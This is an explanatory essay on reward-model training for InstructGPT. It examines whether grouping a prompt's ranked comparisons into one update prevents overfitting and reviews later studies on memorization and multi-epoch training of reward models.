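OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT models of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have reached a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and using it would have required far more computation. The final reward model started from a version of the language model GPT-3 that the developers had trained further on public data sets, mostly for question answering. They said they chose this starting point for historical reasons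 and found similar results with others.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that training for more than one epoch quickly led to overfitting, and that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to performance. They gave both findings alongside the settings for the final, grouped model. If both findings apply to grouped training, grouping prevents overfitting only during the first pass through the data.

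### No figures for shuffled training

Ouyang and colleagues' March 2022 preprint has no numbers comparing shuffled with grouped training, in the main text or the appendices. It doesn't give the validation accuracy or log loss of either model in that comparison, and it has no chart showing when overfitting began.

The paper reports reward model accuracies only from a separate experiment, which tested whether reward models generalize to new labelers. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained on data from four groups at a time, using the same settings as for the final model. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6%. Two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so grouped training produced a model that predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler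 would. The model trained on shuffled comparisons presumably did clearly worse, but its accuracy could have been 70% or 60%.

Ouyang and colleagues also didn't report the settings for the shuffled run, the most important of which is the batch size. If they kept 64 examples per batch and only changed each example from a comparison to a prompt, the number of updates fell from at least 3,100 (with four responses per prompt and no ties) to about 520. With nine responses per prompt, it would have fallen from about 18,700. Grouping would then have both averaged each update over many more comparisons and stopped the same response from recurring in separate updates. A shuffled run with about as many comparisons per batch as the grouped run would have separated these two changes, but they didn't report one. They also didn't say whether they lowered the learning rate for shuffled training or stopped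 it before the overfitting began.

Chance could also account for some of the difference. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the training data and the random starting values of the model's final layer affected their reward models, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the best. Ouyang and colleagues didn't say how many shuffled and grouped models they compared. Still, they called the results of grouping "much improved" and changed their method because of them, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

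The result is therefore credible as a report from experienced developers about their own system, but it can't show how large the effect was or which part of the change produced it. Researchers outside OpenAI can't easily use the original rankings to find out, because Ouyang and colleagues said in their conference paper's checklist that they had not provided the code and data needed to reproduce their main results.

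### The conference version

Ouyang and colleagues published the paper again at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2022. The main text of that version has the same loss formula but gives a different reason for grouping. They write that they train on all the comparisons from a prompt as a single batch element "for computational efficiency" and refer readers to an appendix for details. The main text no longer includes the sentences about overfitting and improved validation results or the footnote about $K-1$ updates.

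Someone reading only the conference paper's main text would conclude that OpenAI grouped comparisons for the same reason as the RankNet developers. The shorter wording isn't evidence that Ouyang and colleagues had changed their minds about overfitting, because they shortened the main text considerably throughout, condensing many other passages and moving material to appendices.

### Whether the method came from RankNet

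RankNet's factorization and InstructGPT's grouped training both score each item once and use all of its comparisons in one update. The InstructGPT preprint and NeurIPS paper give no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from work on search. Neither cites RankNet or any other work by Burges, and both refer to the summarization project for the reward model's loss.

Stiennon and colleagues credited learning to rank for their approach to reward modeling. They cited a textbook on the subject and research on learning from users' clicks, but not the RankNet paper. The credit is for learning a score from comparisons, not for grouping them, since they trained on pairs and didn't describe any grouping.

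The OpenAI researchers may have known about RankNet's factorization without citing it, or they may have thought of grouping on their own. Grouping needs no special insight, because once a labeler has ranked nine responses, a simple way to write the program is to score each response once and compute all the losses from those nine scores.

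## Why might shuffled comparisons overfit when grouped ones do not?

Ouyang and colleagues blamed the overfitting of their shuffled reward model on the correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. That correlation can't fully explain the overfitting, because the grouped model was trained on the same comparisons and labels.

Suppose every comparison has equal weight, and let $\nabla \ell_c(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on comparison $c$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Then

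$$\sum_c \nabla \ell_c(\theta) = \sum_x \sum_{c \in G_x} \nabla \ell_c(\theta),$$

where $G_x$ is the group of comparisons from prompt $x$. The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. Burges and colleagues relied on the same freedom to reorder a sum when they collected RankNet's gradient by document. If a developer computed the gradient over the whole training set before every update, shuffled and grouped training would produce identical models.

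Correlated comparisons contain less information than the same number of independent ones. This raises the risk of overfitting equally for both methods, because they minimize the same total loss. The methods differ in when they update the parameters and, in practice, often also in how large the updates are and how much each prompt counts.

### Two updates instead of one

Take two comparisons with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a learning rate $\eta$. Updating after each comparison gives

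$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_1(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, g_2(\theta_1).$$

The program computes the second gradient at $\theta_1$, after the parameters have moved. To first order, $g_2(\theta_1) = g_2(\theta_0) - \eta H_2\, g_1(\theta_0)$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second comparison's loss. Substituting this gives

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1 + O(\eta^3),$$

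with everything on the right computed at $\theta_0$. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, derived this expansion for two successive batches. A single update on the summed loss gives only $\theta_0 - \eta(g_1 + g_2)$, so the two procedures differ by a term of second order in the learning rate. Halving the learning rate halves the movement but cuts the difference to about a quarter. This fits RankNet's similar convergence with one update per pair and one per query.

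For pairwise comparisons, the second-order term reflects how one update changes the size of the next. Suppose A beats B in one comparison and C in the next. The first update raises A's score, so the model already favors A over C and the second update is smaller. If the second comparison is B over C instead, the first update has lowered B's score, so the second update is larger and raises it back up.

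### How far the scores move

The size of this effect is easiest to see in an example without a network. Four items each have one adjustable score, which starts at 0. The labeler ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the learning rate is 0.5.

With six successive updates, the first comparison, A over B, moves A to 0.25 and B to −0.25. A now leads C by 0.25, so the push from A over C is 0.44 instead of 0.50, and A rises to 0.47. The remaining comparisons follow in the order shown in the table.

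| Method | A | B | C | D | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update on the summed loss | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.38 |
| Six updates (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD) | 0.66 | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.67 | 0.40 |
| One update on the averaged loss | 0.125 | 0.042 | −0.042 | −0.125 | 0.63 |

The average loss was 0.69 at the start. Six separate updates move the scores almost as far as the single summed update, while the averaged update moves them only a sixth as far as the summed one. Total step length therefore matters much more in this example than grouping the comparisons. A developer who replaced the six updates with one averaged update at the same learning rate would move A's score about a fifth as far, and might attribute any difference in results to grouping.

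The same thing happens with realistic batches, because programs usually average the loss over a batch. In a shuffled batch of 64 comparisons, each comparison has a weight of 1/64. In a grouped batch of 64 prompts with four responses each, averaging within every prompt gives each comparison a weight of 1/384. Under plain gradient descent, where the step is the learning rate times the gradient, each comparison therefore has six times as much effect in shuffled training. With nine responses per prompt, it has 36 times as much.

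A developer could compensate by raising the learning rate. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained an image classifier with batches of up to 8,192 images instead of 256. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, building up to it gradually at the start of training, and lost no accuracy. *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that this rule is just a consequence of averaging the gradients in each batch. If the program adds them up instead, the learning rate can stay the same, and a large batch approximates a series of small ones with slightly outdated gradients.

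Goyal and colleagues noted that the approximation requires the gradients to stay nearly constant over all the small steps, which they do not do early in training. *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2021) points out that one enlarged step reproduces only the first-order terms of the small steps, and that the error grows with the number of steps it replaces.

Longer steps can cause overfitting because training on the pairwise logistic loss has no natural stopping point. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The training data compare the first item with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first item wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. Whichever item wins, the training loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the loser's. With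 probability 0.27 the winner is the third item, which has the lower true score.

When one labeler ranks each set of responses once, each pair of responses is compared only once, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's grows toward infinity. A network can't set each score separately, as a table can, so it can approach an infinite gap only by learning to tell individual responses apart.

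Overconfidence alone can't explain InstructGPT's result, because grouping improved accuracy as well as log loss. If longer steps were the cause, they must also have changed how the model ranked some responses, for instance by fitting labelers' mistakes.

### Counting updates with Adam

The sixfold difference from averaging nearly disappears with Adam, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, $\hat m$, and of their squares, $\hat v$. The step is

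$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, pointed out that multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, so the factor cancels. They also showed that a parameter usually moves by no more than about $\alpha$ in one update. With Adam, then, the number of updates sets a rough limit on how far training can move a parameter.

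The table compares the number of updates for one pass through 33,000 prompts. InstructGPT's learning rate fell along a cosine curve from $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to a tenth of that, so it averaged about 55% of the starting value. The last column applies this schedule to all three cases.

| Training | Comparisons | Updates | Rough limit on a parameter's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, 64 prompts per batch | 198,000 to 1,188,000 | 516 | 0.003 |
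| Shuffled, 64 comparisons per batch, $K = 4$ | 198,000 | 3,094 | 0.015 |
| Shuffled, 64 comparisons per batch, $K = 9$ | 1,188,000 | 18,563 | 0.092 |

The shuffled rows are an illustration, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't report the batch size of their shuffled run. If they used 64 comparisons, shuffling let the parameters move 6 to 36 times as far. They found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a change this large could still have an effect.

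The difference in movement would be smaller than the difference between the limits. Adam takes shorter steps when recent gradients vary more, and gradients from 64 comparisons vary more than gradients from 384. If sampling noise dominates and the comparisons are independent, six times as many updates produce only about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4, times as much movement in a consistent direction.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives a matching rule, in which Adam's learning rate changes with the square root of the batch size and the decay rates of its two running averages, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, also change. The InstructGPT developers set these decay rates to 0.9 and 0.95. If the batch shrank from 384 comparisons to 64, the rule would lower the starting learning rate to about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ and raise the decay rates to 0.983 and 0.992. The right adjustment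 is probably smaller, because comparisons within a group are correlated and 384 of them reduce the noise less than 384 independent ones would.

Leaving $\beta_2$ unchanged could hurt shuffled training for a reason unrelated to repeated responses. When $\beta_2$ is 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence on $\hat v$ after about 13.5 updates. With four responses per prompt, those updates cover about 5,200 comparisons in grouped training but only about 860 in shuffled training. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that, for a language model with 30 million parameters, holding the half-life constant in amount of text, rather than holding $\beta_2$ constant, significantly improved results with small batches.

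### Meeting the same response again

According to the InstructGPT footnote, shuffled comparisons overfit because data is repeated within an epoch. This explanation treats one shuffled pass as if it were several epochs. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) describes training for $E$ epochs as roughly the same as one pass through a shuffled data set containing $E$ copies of everything. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight comparisons, so one shuffled pass resembles eight epochs for the responses, though not for the comparisons themselves.

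Memorization could then do harm within a single pass. Suppose the model first trains on A over B. The update raises A's score partly through general features, such as a correct answer, and partly through details that only A has, such as an unusual phrase. A large network has enough parameters to raise A's score through those details without much effect on other responses. When the model reaches A over C a thousand updates later, it can predict the result by recognizing A. If this keeps happening, training strengthens the parts of the network that rely on recognition. The model has not learned scores for the details of a new response, so those parts add a nearly arbitrary amount to its score.

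This shortcut is unusually effective with rankings because their labels are consistent. Once the model has memorized a suitable score for each of nine responses, it can predict all 36 comparisons, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The shortcut works best for responses near the top or bottom. The best response wins all eight of its comparisons, so every update from them pushes its score up, whereas the fifth-best wins four and loses four. Memorizing only the prompt would not help, because anything added to both scores cancels when they are compared.

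Repeat visits also make up most of a shuffled pass. Each response has one first visit out of $K-1$, so two-thirds of the visits are repeats when $K = 4$ and seven-eighths when $K = 9$. At a fraction $t$ of the way through the pass, the chance that the model has already trained on a given response in the next comparison is about

$$1 - (1-t)^{K-2}.$$

Halfway through a shuffled pass, the chance that a response in the next comparison has already appeared in an earlier one is 75% for rankings of four responses and 99% for rankings of nine. With rankings of nine, almost every response in the second half of the pass would therefore be a repeat, while every response in the validation set is new to the model.

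With grouped training, the model may memorize A just as well, but it isn't trained on A again until the next epoch. If so, grouping would only postpone the overfitting, which is consistent with InstructGPT's report that further epochs quickly overfit the model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) likewise got their best validation results after one epoch in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*

In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) tested a similar mechanism in networks that predict whether a user of Alibaba's shopping sites will click on an advertisement. Test performance rose throughout the first epoch and dropped abruptly at the start of the second. The first layer of these networks turns each user feature and item number into a short list of values, which the later layers use to make the prediction.

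At the start of the second epoch, the first layer's output suddenly made clicked and unclicked training examples much easier to separate, because the layer had already trained on them, but test examples became no easier to separate. The later layers changed rapidly at the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues froze the later layers after the first epoch, the drop in test performance was much milder. When they continued to train only those layers, the drop returned. It disappeared when they removed the item numbers, the features that best identify individual examples, though the model then performed worse overall.

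The text of a response identifies it at least as precisely as an item number, so a reward model could behave in the same way. However, an average advertised item appeared 11 times within one epoch of the Alibaba data, and performance still rose until the second epoch. Apparently only repeating whole examples did damage there, and two comparisons that share a response repeat only part of an example. Repeated responses may still harm a reward model more, because a response that won its first comparison in a ranking will probably win the next, while one user's decision to click on an item does little to predict the next user's.

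Repetition doesn't always harm reward models, either. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which studies reward models' tendency to favor long answers, includes an analysis in which training for five epochs didn't significantly reduce accuracy on held-out data. The models could still have grown more overconfident, which accuracy doesn't measure, but the result counts against the idea that every repetition makes a reward model worse at choosing between responses.

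### More updates and unequal weights

If the examples are independent, splitting a large batch into several smaller updates usually reduces overfitting. Roberts showed that, averaged over possible data sets, the second-order term in the expansion acts like a penalty on the gap between test and training loss. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, confirmed the benefit of small batches by training an image classifier for 9,725 updates at every batch size, tuning the learning rate each time. Test accuracy fell from 94.9% with 2,048 images per batch to 92.5% with 16,384. So making more updates, each noisier, is unlikely to cause overfitting unless those updates reuse data or add up to longer steps.

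Roberts also gave a formula that shows why reuse matters. An update on batch $\mathcal{B}$ changes the loss on batch $\mathcal{A}$ by an average of

$$-\eta\left[\,\lVert G\rVert^2 + \frac{|\mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{B}|}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\,\right],$$

where $G$ is the average gradient over all possible examples and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary around it. The first term lowers the loss on new data as well. The second appears only if the batches share examples, and it lowers the loss on those examples without helping on new data.

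Batches of shuffled comparisons share responses rather than whole examples, but their gradients are still correlated, so something like the second term should remain. The correlation can also be negative. Suppose three responses are ranked A, B, C from best to worst. A over B and A over C both push A's score up, and A over C and B over C both push C's score down, but A over B pushes B's score down while B over C pushes it up. Two of the three pairs of comparisons therefore reinforce each other, and one pair conflicts.

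*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) analyzes a related case, in which several successive updates use the same batch. The protective effect then depends on the size of each small step rather than their total, so splitting one step into several on the same batch weakens it. Shuffled comparisons fall somewhere between this case and using fresh data for every update.

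Another possible explanation is that shuffled training weights prompts unequally, which Lambert gives as one reason for averaging within each prompt. Suppose half the prompts have four responses and half have nine. In shuffled training, the prompts with nine responses supply 86% of the comparisons, so the model learns mostly from half of the prompts. This could worsen the validation results, but it doesn't explain why the model would overfit within one pass. Unequal weighting also can't explain any difference between shuffled and grouped training when every prompt has the same number of responses.

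Of these explanations, repeated visits fit the reports best, because they account for both the overfitting in the first pass and the grouped model's trouble in later epochs. Longer steps probably contributed if OpenAI kept the same batch size and learning rate. *HRLAIF* (2024), on training language models with AI feedback, also reports that a reward model easily overfit on randomly shuffled pairs, and that its developers switched to grouping. The effect is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to OpenAI's system. But this second report doesn't help to separate the causes, because the switch also put all of a prompt's comparisons into one batch, which changed both the number of visits and the batch size.

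### An experiment to separate the explanations

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several settings, could measure each effect while holding the others fixed. Take 33,000 prompts, half with four ranked responses and half with nine, which gives 693,000 comparisons if there are no ties. The experiment would vary four things:

| What varies | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
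| Where a prompt's comparisons go | All in the same update | Scattered at random |
| Updates in one epoch | 516 | 2,063 |
| Sum of the learning rates over all updates | Same as InstructGPT's | Four times as large |
| Weight | Equal for every prompt | Equal for every comparison |

Grouped runs would use batches of 64 or 16 prompts, and scattered runs would use batches of 1,344 or 336 comparisons to match their numbers of updates. The runs with smaller batches would make 2,063 updates, four times as many as the others, so they would use a quarter of the learning rate to keep the sum of the learning rates constant. Scattered runs can reweight the comparisons to give every prompt equal weight, as long as the average weight stays the same.

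This makes 16 combinations. Five runs of each, with different random orders and starting values, would show how much of any difference is due to chance. All runs should use the same half-life for Adam's running averages, measured in comparisons. None should use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, because rescaling the loss changes the strength of weight decay relative to the data, as Goyal and colleagues pointed out.

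If repeated visits are the cause, the shuffled runs should overfit at both numbers of updates and both step lengths. If the number of updates is the cause, all runs with 2,063 updates should do worse, including the grouped ones. If total step length is the cause, the runs with the larger sum of learning rates should do worse, and if weighting is the cause, the runs that count every comparison equally should. Every run needs the same validation measure, with accuracy and log loss averaged first within prompts and then across them. Otherwise a run could look better only because its training weights matched those used in validation.

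The developer could also test for memorization directly. In an ordinary first pass through the data, every example is new, so the loss just before each update is a fair estimate of the loss on new data. In the scattered runs, the developer could record that loss separately for comparisons in which both responses are new and for comparisons that include a response from an earlier update. If the model is memorizing responses, the loss should be clearly lower for comparisons with a repeated response than for entirely new ones at the same stage of training.

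Scattering also makes the gradient less noisy, because a scattered batch of 1,344 comparisons covers far more prompts than a grouped batch of 64 prompts. The main experiment can't remove this difference, but a smaller test avoids it by using two comparisons from each set of four responses. One version picks two random comparisons with no response in common, such as A over B and C over D. The other picks two that share a response, such as A over B and A over C. Each of the six possible comparisons is equally likely in both versions, and the number of comparisons, prompts and updates is the same. If developers shuffle both data sets and only the model trained on the second overfits, the shared responses are responsible. The second version necessarily has three different responses per prompt instead of four.

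A developer choosing a training method would also want to know whether tuning removes the difference. Smith and colleagues compared batch sizes with a fixed number of epochs and with a fixed number of updates, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. If shuffled training with its own best learning rate matched grouped training, grouping would still save computation but would not be needed to prevent overfitting.

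Repeated visits and step length may reinforce each other, so it matters to test the settings in combination. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam and high learning rates made the drop in the second epoch worse, while an extremely low learning rate made it less noticeable but also produced a worse model. If reward models behave similarly, scattering would do most of its harm in runs with longer steps, and an experiment that used only short steps would miss the effect.

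## What do later experiments show about repeated data in reward models?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model on the same rankings, once with grouped comparisons and once with shuffled ones. Later developers who group their comparisons cite InstructGPT instead. For example, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, trained a Chinese reward model on prompts with about five responses each. Their program put all of a prompt's responses in one batch if they fitted and moved any left over to a later batch. It compared only responses in the same batch, so no response appeared in two batches, but some comparisons could be lost when a prompt's responses were split. They cited InstructGPT for the claim that this reduces overfitting. Their own experiments varied the training data and model size, not the batching.

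Experiments that repeat the whole training set are the next best evidence, because if training a reward model on the same response again makes the model worse, a second epoch should too.

### Memorization in two sets of human preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did best on validation data after one epoch. They used two collections of conversations between people and language models, in which a turn is one user message and the model responses to it.

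| | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,400 | 770 |
| Conversations | 8,000 | 17,800 |
| Turns | 27,200 | 45,800 |
| Responses per turn | 3.75 on average in the first turn, then 2 | 4 |
| User's judgment | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | The best response |
| Comparisons | 57,900 | 137,000 |

PRISM's scores rank all the responses, so four responses to one prompt give up to six comparisons. Each of the 19,200 later turns gives at most one comparison, so at least two-thirds of PRISM's comparisons come from first turns, where they overlap. Community users chose only a favorite, so four responses give three comparisons. The favorite appears in all three and always wins, while each of the other responses appears once and loses.

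Verhoeven and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained only 22.5 million added parameters. Earlier research suggests that this method leads to less memorization than training the whole model. They first trained the model for one epoch to imitate the preferred responses, then for three epochs on the pairwise logistic loss, with some additions. The model had therefore already trained on the text of the preferred responses before the first epoch of reward training.

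To measure memorization, they compared how a model treats a comparison it has trained on with how a similar model treats the same comparison without having trained on it. Let $p$ be the probability that a reward model gives to the user's actual choice. The memorization of a comparison is

$$E[\,p \mid \text{comparison in the training data}\,] - E[\,p \mid \text{comparison held out}\,].$$

If models trained on a comparison give the user's choice an average probability of 0.95, and models trained without it give an average of 0.60, the comparison's memorization is 0.35. A comparison that both sets of models predict with near certainty has a memorization close to zero, because the models can predict it from other training data.

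Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the two averages for each collection by training one model on each of 25 subsets. Every comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other 5. They acknowledged that five models give a noisy estimate of the second average.

They left out whole users rather than single comparisons, so all the comparisons from one user's prompt were either in a subset or missing from it. This kept almost all prompts from appearing in both the training and held-out data. But about 2% of the time, Community users started from a ready-made prompt that other users also received, so the same prompt could be in the training data through one user and held out through another.

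Leaving out whole users also limits what the measurement can show about repeated responses. When a model trains on A over B, it also trains on A over C and on everything else from that user. A high memorization score could come from the model having learned that pair, response A, or the user's habits. To isolate the effect of the repeated response, the researchers would have had to train some models on A over B but not on A over C.

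### What the models memorized

Training on a comparison usually raised the probability the model assigned to it, but rarely by much. The models mostly memorized comparisons in which the user strongly preferred one response. As the gap between the user's PRISM scores for the two responses grew, the probability rose steadily in models that had trained on the comparison, but hardly changed in the other models except at the extremes.

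Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the model lowering its training loss where it is safe to do so, by widening the gap between two scores that are already in the right order. This fits the pairwise logistic loss, which always falls further as that gap grows. In PRISM, the training loss also used the user's score gap, which could have produced some of the pattern. The Community loss did not use the user's score gap, but the same relationship appeared there when the researchers estimated gaps from cases where several users judged the same responses.

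The reward models also memorized features of how the data was produced. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the first-turn responses, and the reward models learned to favor the styles of some of them. The reward models then had to memorize the cases in which a user preferred a response from a less popular model. They also tended to favor longer responses and memorized the exceptions. So a reward model that overfits may be learning shortcuts shared by many responses as well as the peculiarities of single ones.

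### The drop at the end of each epoch

The training loss fell sharply at each boundary between epochs. The model sees each comparison for the first time in the first epoch and has trained on all of them by the start of the second. Nothing else about the data changes at the boundary, so if the model had learned only general rules, the loss would keep falling smoothly. A sudden drop means that the model does better on these particular comparisons because it has trained on them before. Five of the models continued for ten epochs, and the pattern persisted.

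Accuracy on held-out data fell over the same period, from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community. Validation loss was also lowest after one epoch. These results support Ouyang and colleagues' warning about training for several epochs, which the InstructGPT paper gave without figures. The drop in accuracy is modest, though, given that the model had trained on every comparison three times.

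A three-billion-parameter model in the same family memorized slightly more than the small one and did little better on held-out comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model was twice that size, and a model that large might memorize even more.

### When a second epoch helped

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, got a different result. They noted that several recent reward models had been trained for more than the usual single epoch, with no published test to support the choice. They therefore trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and scored them on a new benchmark. In most of its six subject areas, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

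The table gives the average benchmark scores. "Tulu" refers to both a language model with eight billion parameters and a collection of 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o judged. Skywork is a collection of 80,000 comparisons from existing data sets, and Qwen is a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
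| Tulu | Tulu | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch raised the average in four of the five cases and lowered it at the highest learning rate. A third epoch never beat the second, so Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments. The best model had trained for two epochs in eight of the eighteen combinations of starting model and training data.

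Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Elsewhere in the same work, two reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9, so chance can shift a score by about a point. That is enough to explain the gain from a second epoch with Qwen and perhaps the one with Skywork, but not the gains of about three points in the first two rows or the losses at the highest learning rate.

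The first three rows also suggest that the second epoch helped by increasing the total amount of training. Three epochs at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and one epoch at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ both gave a score of 60.0. If both runs used the same learning rate schedule, their learning rates summed over all updates were equal. When all nine runs are ordered by total training, measured as the learning rate times the number of epochs, the score rises from 57.2 at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to 63.5 at $6 \times 10^{-6}$, then falls to 61.9 at $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 55.6 at $20 \times 10^{-6}$ and 49.8 at $60 \times 10^{-6}$.

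So one epoch at the lower learning rates may have been too little training, and the second epoch made up for it. If so, one epoch at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ should do about as well as two at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but the sweep didn't include that run. The low scores in the third row also don't prove that repetition lowered them, because the model already scored worse there after one epoch.

The harm from too much training also depended on the reward model's task. Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained for one and three epochs at the highest learning rate. When the reward model chose the best of 16 responses, the average score on a set of standard tests fell from 51.5 with the one-epoch model to 48.0 with the three-epoch model. When it supplied the reward for training a language model, the resulting language models scored almost the same, 60.7 with the one-epoch reward model and 60.2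 with the three-epoch one.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Verhoeven and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on new users from the same collection, while Malik and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on a separate benchmark. Most of the benchmark therefore wouldn't show a difference if a second epoch had only made a model overconfident.

The labels also differed. PRISM and Community record the tastes of individual users, who often disagree, so a model that memorizes one user's choice learns little about the next user. GPT-4o judged all the Tulu comparisons and may have applied more consistent standards, in which case training on them again would reinforce rules that also hold for new responses. Neither study tested this explanation, and the models also differed in size and training method.

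Together, the two studies make it hard to defend a general rule that reward models must train for exactly one epoch. The best number of epochs depends at least on the learning rate, and probably also on the choice of data.

### An earlier explanation and its remedy

Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reward models deteriorate after one epoch because the logistic loss works badly on data sets where many pairs are rarely compared. In their example with three items, a single comparison could push two scores infinitely far apart. They also proved that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-item problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the scores that minimize the training loss have an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. But if the number of comparisons grows without limit while each pair's share of them stays fixed, the scores approach their true values.

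Their remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels during training. An ordinary label is 1 for the response that the judge preferred and 0 for the other. After each epoch, the method moves the labels toward the model's own predictions. Let $d$ be the preferred response's score minus the other's, and let $y$ be the softened label of the preferred response. The loss is then

$$-y \log \sigma(d) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

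and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - y$. With $y = 1$ the derivative never reaches zero, so the scores keep moving apart. With $y = 0.7$ it reaches zero when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.7, which is a score difference of 0.85.

When a pair is compared many times in the data, its predicted probability becomes well supported before its labels have changed much. The prediction for a pair compared only once moves slowly, so it is still near one half when the label starts to soften. The label then drifts toward one half, and the pair stops affecting the scores. Zhu and colleagues reported that softened labels gave better results than ordinary labels, both in simulations with a separate score for each item and with neural networks.

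The later experiments support part of this account. Verhoeven and colleagues found their models memorizing comparisons with a clear winner, as one would expect if the loss rewards ever larger gaps between scores. But Malik and colleagues' models improved in a second epoch with ordinary labels, so the logistic loss doesn't always make models worse after one epoch. The theory also describes the scores that training would eventually reach, but not how quickly it would reach them. And because grouped and shuffled training minimize the same loss when every comparison has equal weight, the theory can't explain why InstructGPT's developers saw overfitting only when comparisons were shuffled.

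### Repeated epochs and repeated responses

Repeating whole epochs is only a rough substitute for the repeated responses that Ouyang and colleagues blamed for overfitting. A second epoch contains no new labels, but when a response reappears in later comparisons within the first epoch, the labels are partly new.

Suppose the model has trained on A over B and next comes to the comparison of A and C. If all orders of the three responses were equally likely to begin with, A's win over B raises the chance that A also beats C from one half to two-thirds. More generally, after $m$ wins and $n$ losses for a response, the chance that it wins its next comparison is

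$$\frac{m+1}{m+n+2}.$$

A response with seven wins and no losses has an 8 in 9 chance of winning its last comparison, so a model that recognizes the response can predict the label fairly well. For a response with four wins and three losses, the chance is only 5 in 9, so the label still carries a good deal of information. In a second epoch, a model that has memorized the comparison can predict its label with certainty.

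Experiments with repeated epochs could therefore overstate the harm from shuffling, because later comparisons in a shuffled ranking add new information, which may offset some of the memorization. They could also understate it, because two or three epochs repeat each comparison far fewer times than a shuffled ranking of nine repeats each response.

Memorizing responses within an epoch would also be harder to see in the training loss. When a second epoch starts, every comparison is a repeat, so the loss drops suddenly. In shuffled training, the share of repeated responses rises gradually through the first epoch, so the loss would fall slightly faster than it would without memorization, but with no sudden drop.

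Verhoeven and colleagues' data contain many overlapping comparisons, but their description of training doesn't specify whether comparisons from the same prompt shared a batch. If they were scattered, a first-turn response in PRISM could have contributed to three separate updates in the first epoch, and one epoch was still better than three. Even then, we would need validation results from partway through the first epoch to tell whether the model had already begun to overfit. Malik and colleagues trained their reward models on data with two responses per prompt, so the first epoch probably contained little of the repetition in the training of InstructGPT's shuffled model.

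## How much independent evidence do the comparisons from one ranking contain?

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but these contain less information than 36 separate judgments by different people about different prompts would. Ouyang and colleagues called the comparisons within a labeling task very correlated but didn't measure the correlation. The comparisons aren't independent, partly because some follow logically from others and partly because one mistake by the labeler can make several of them wrong.

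### Comparisons that follow from others

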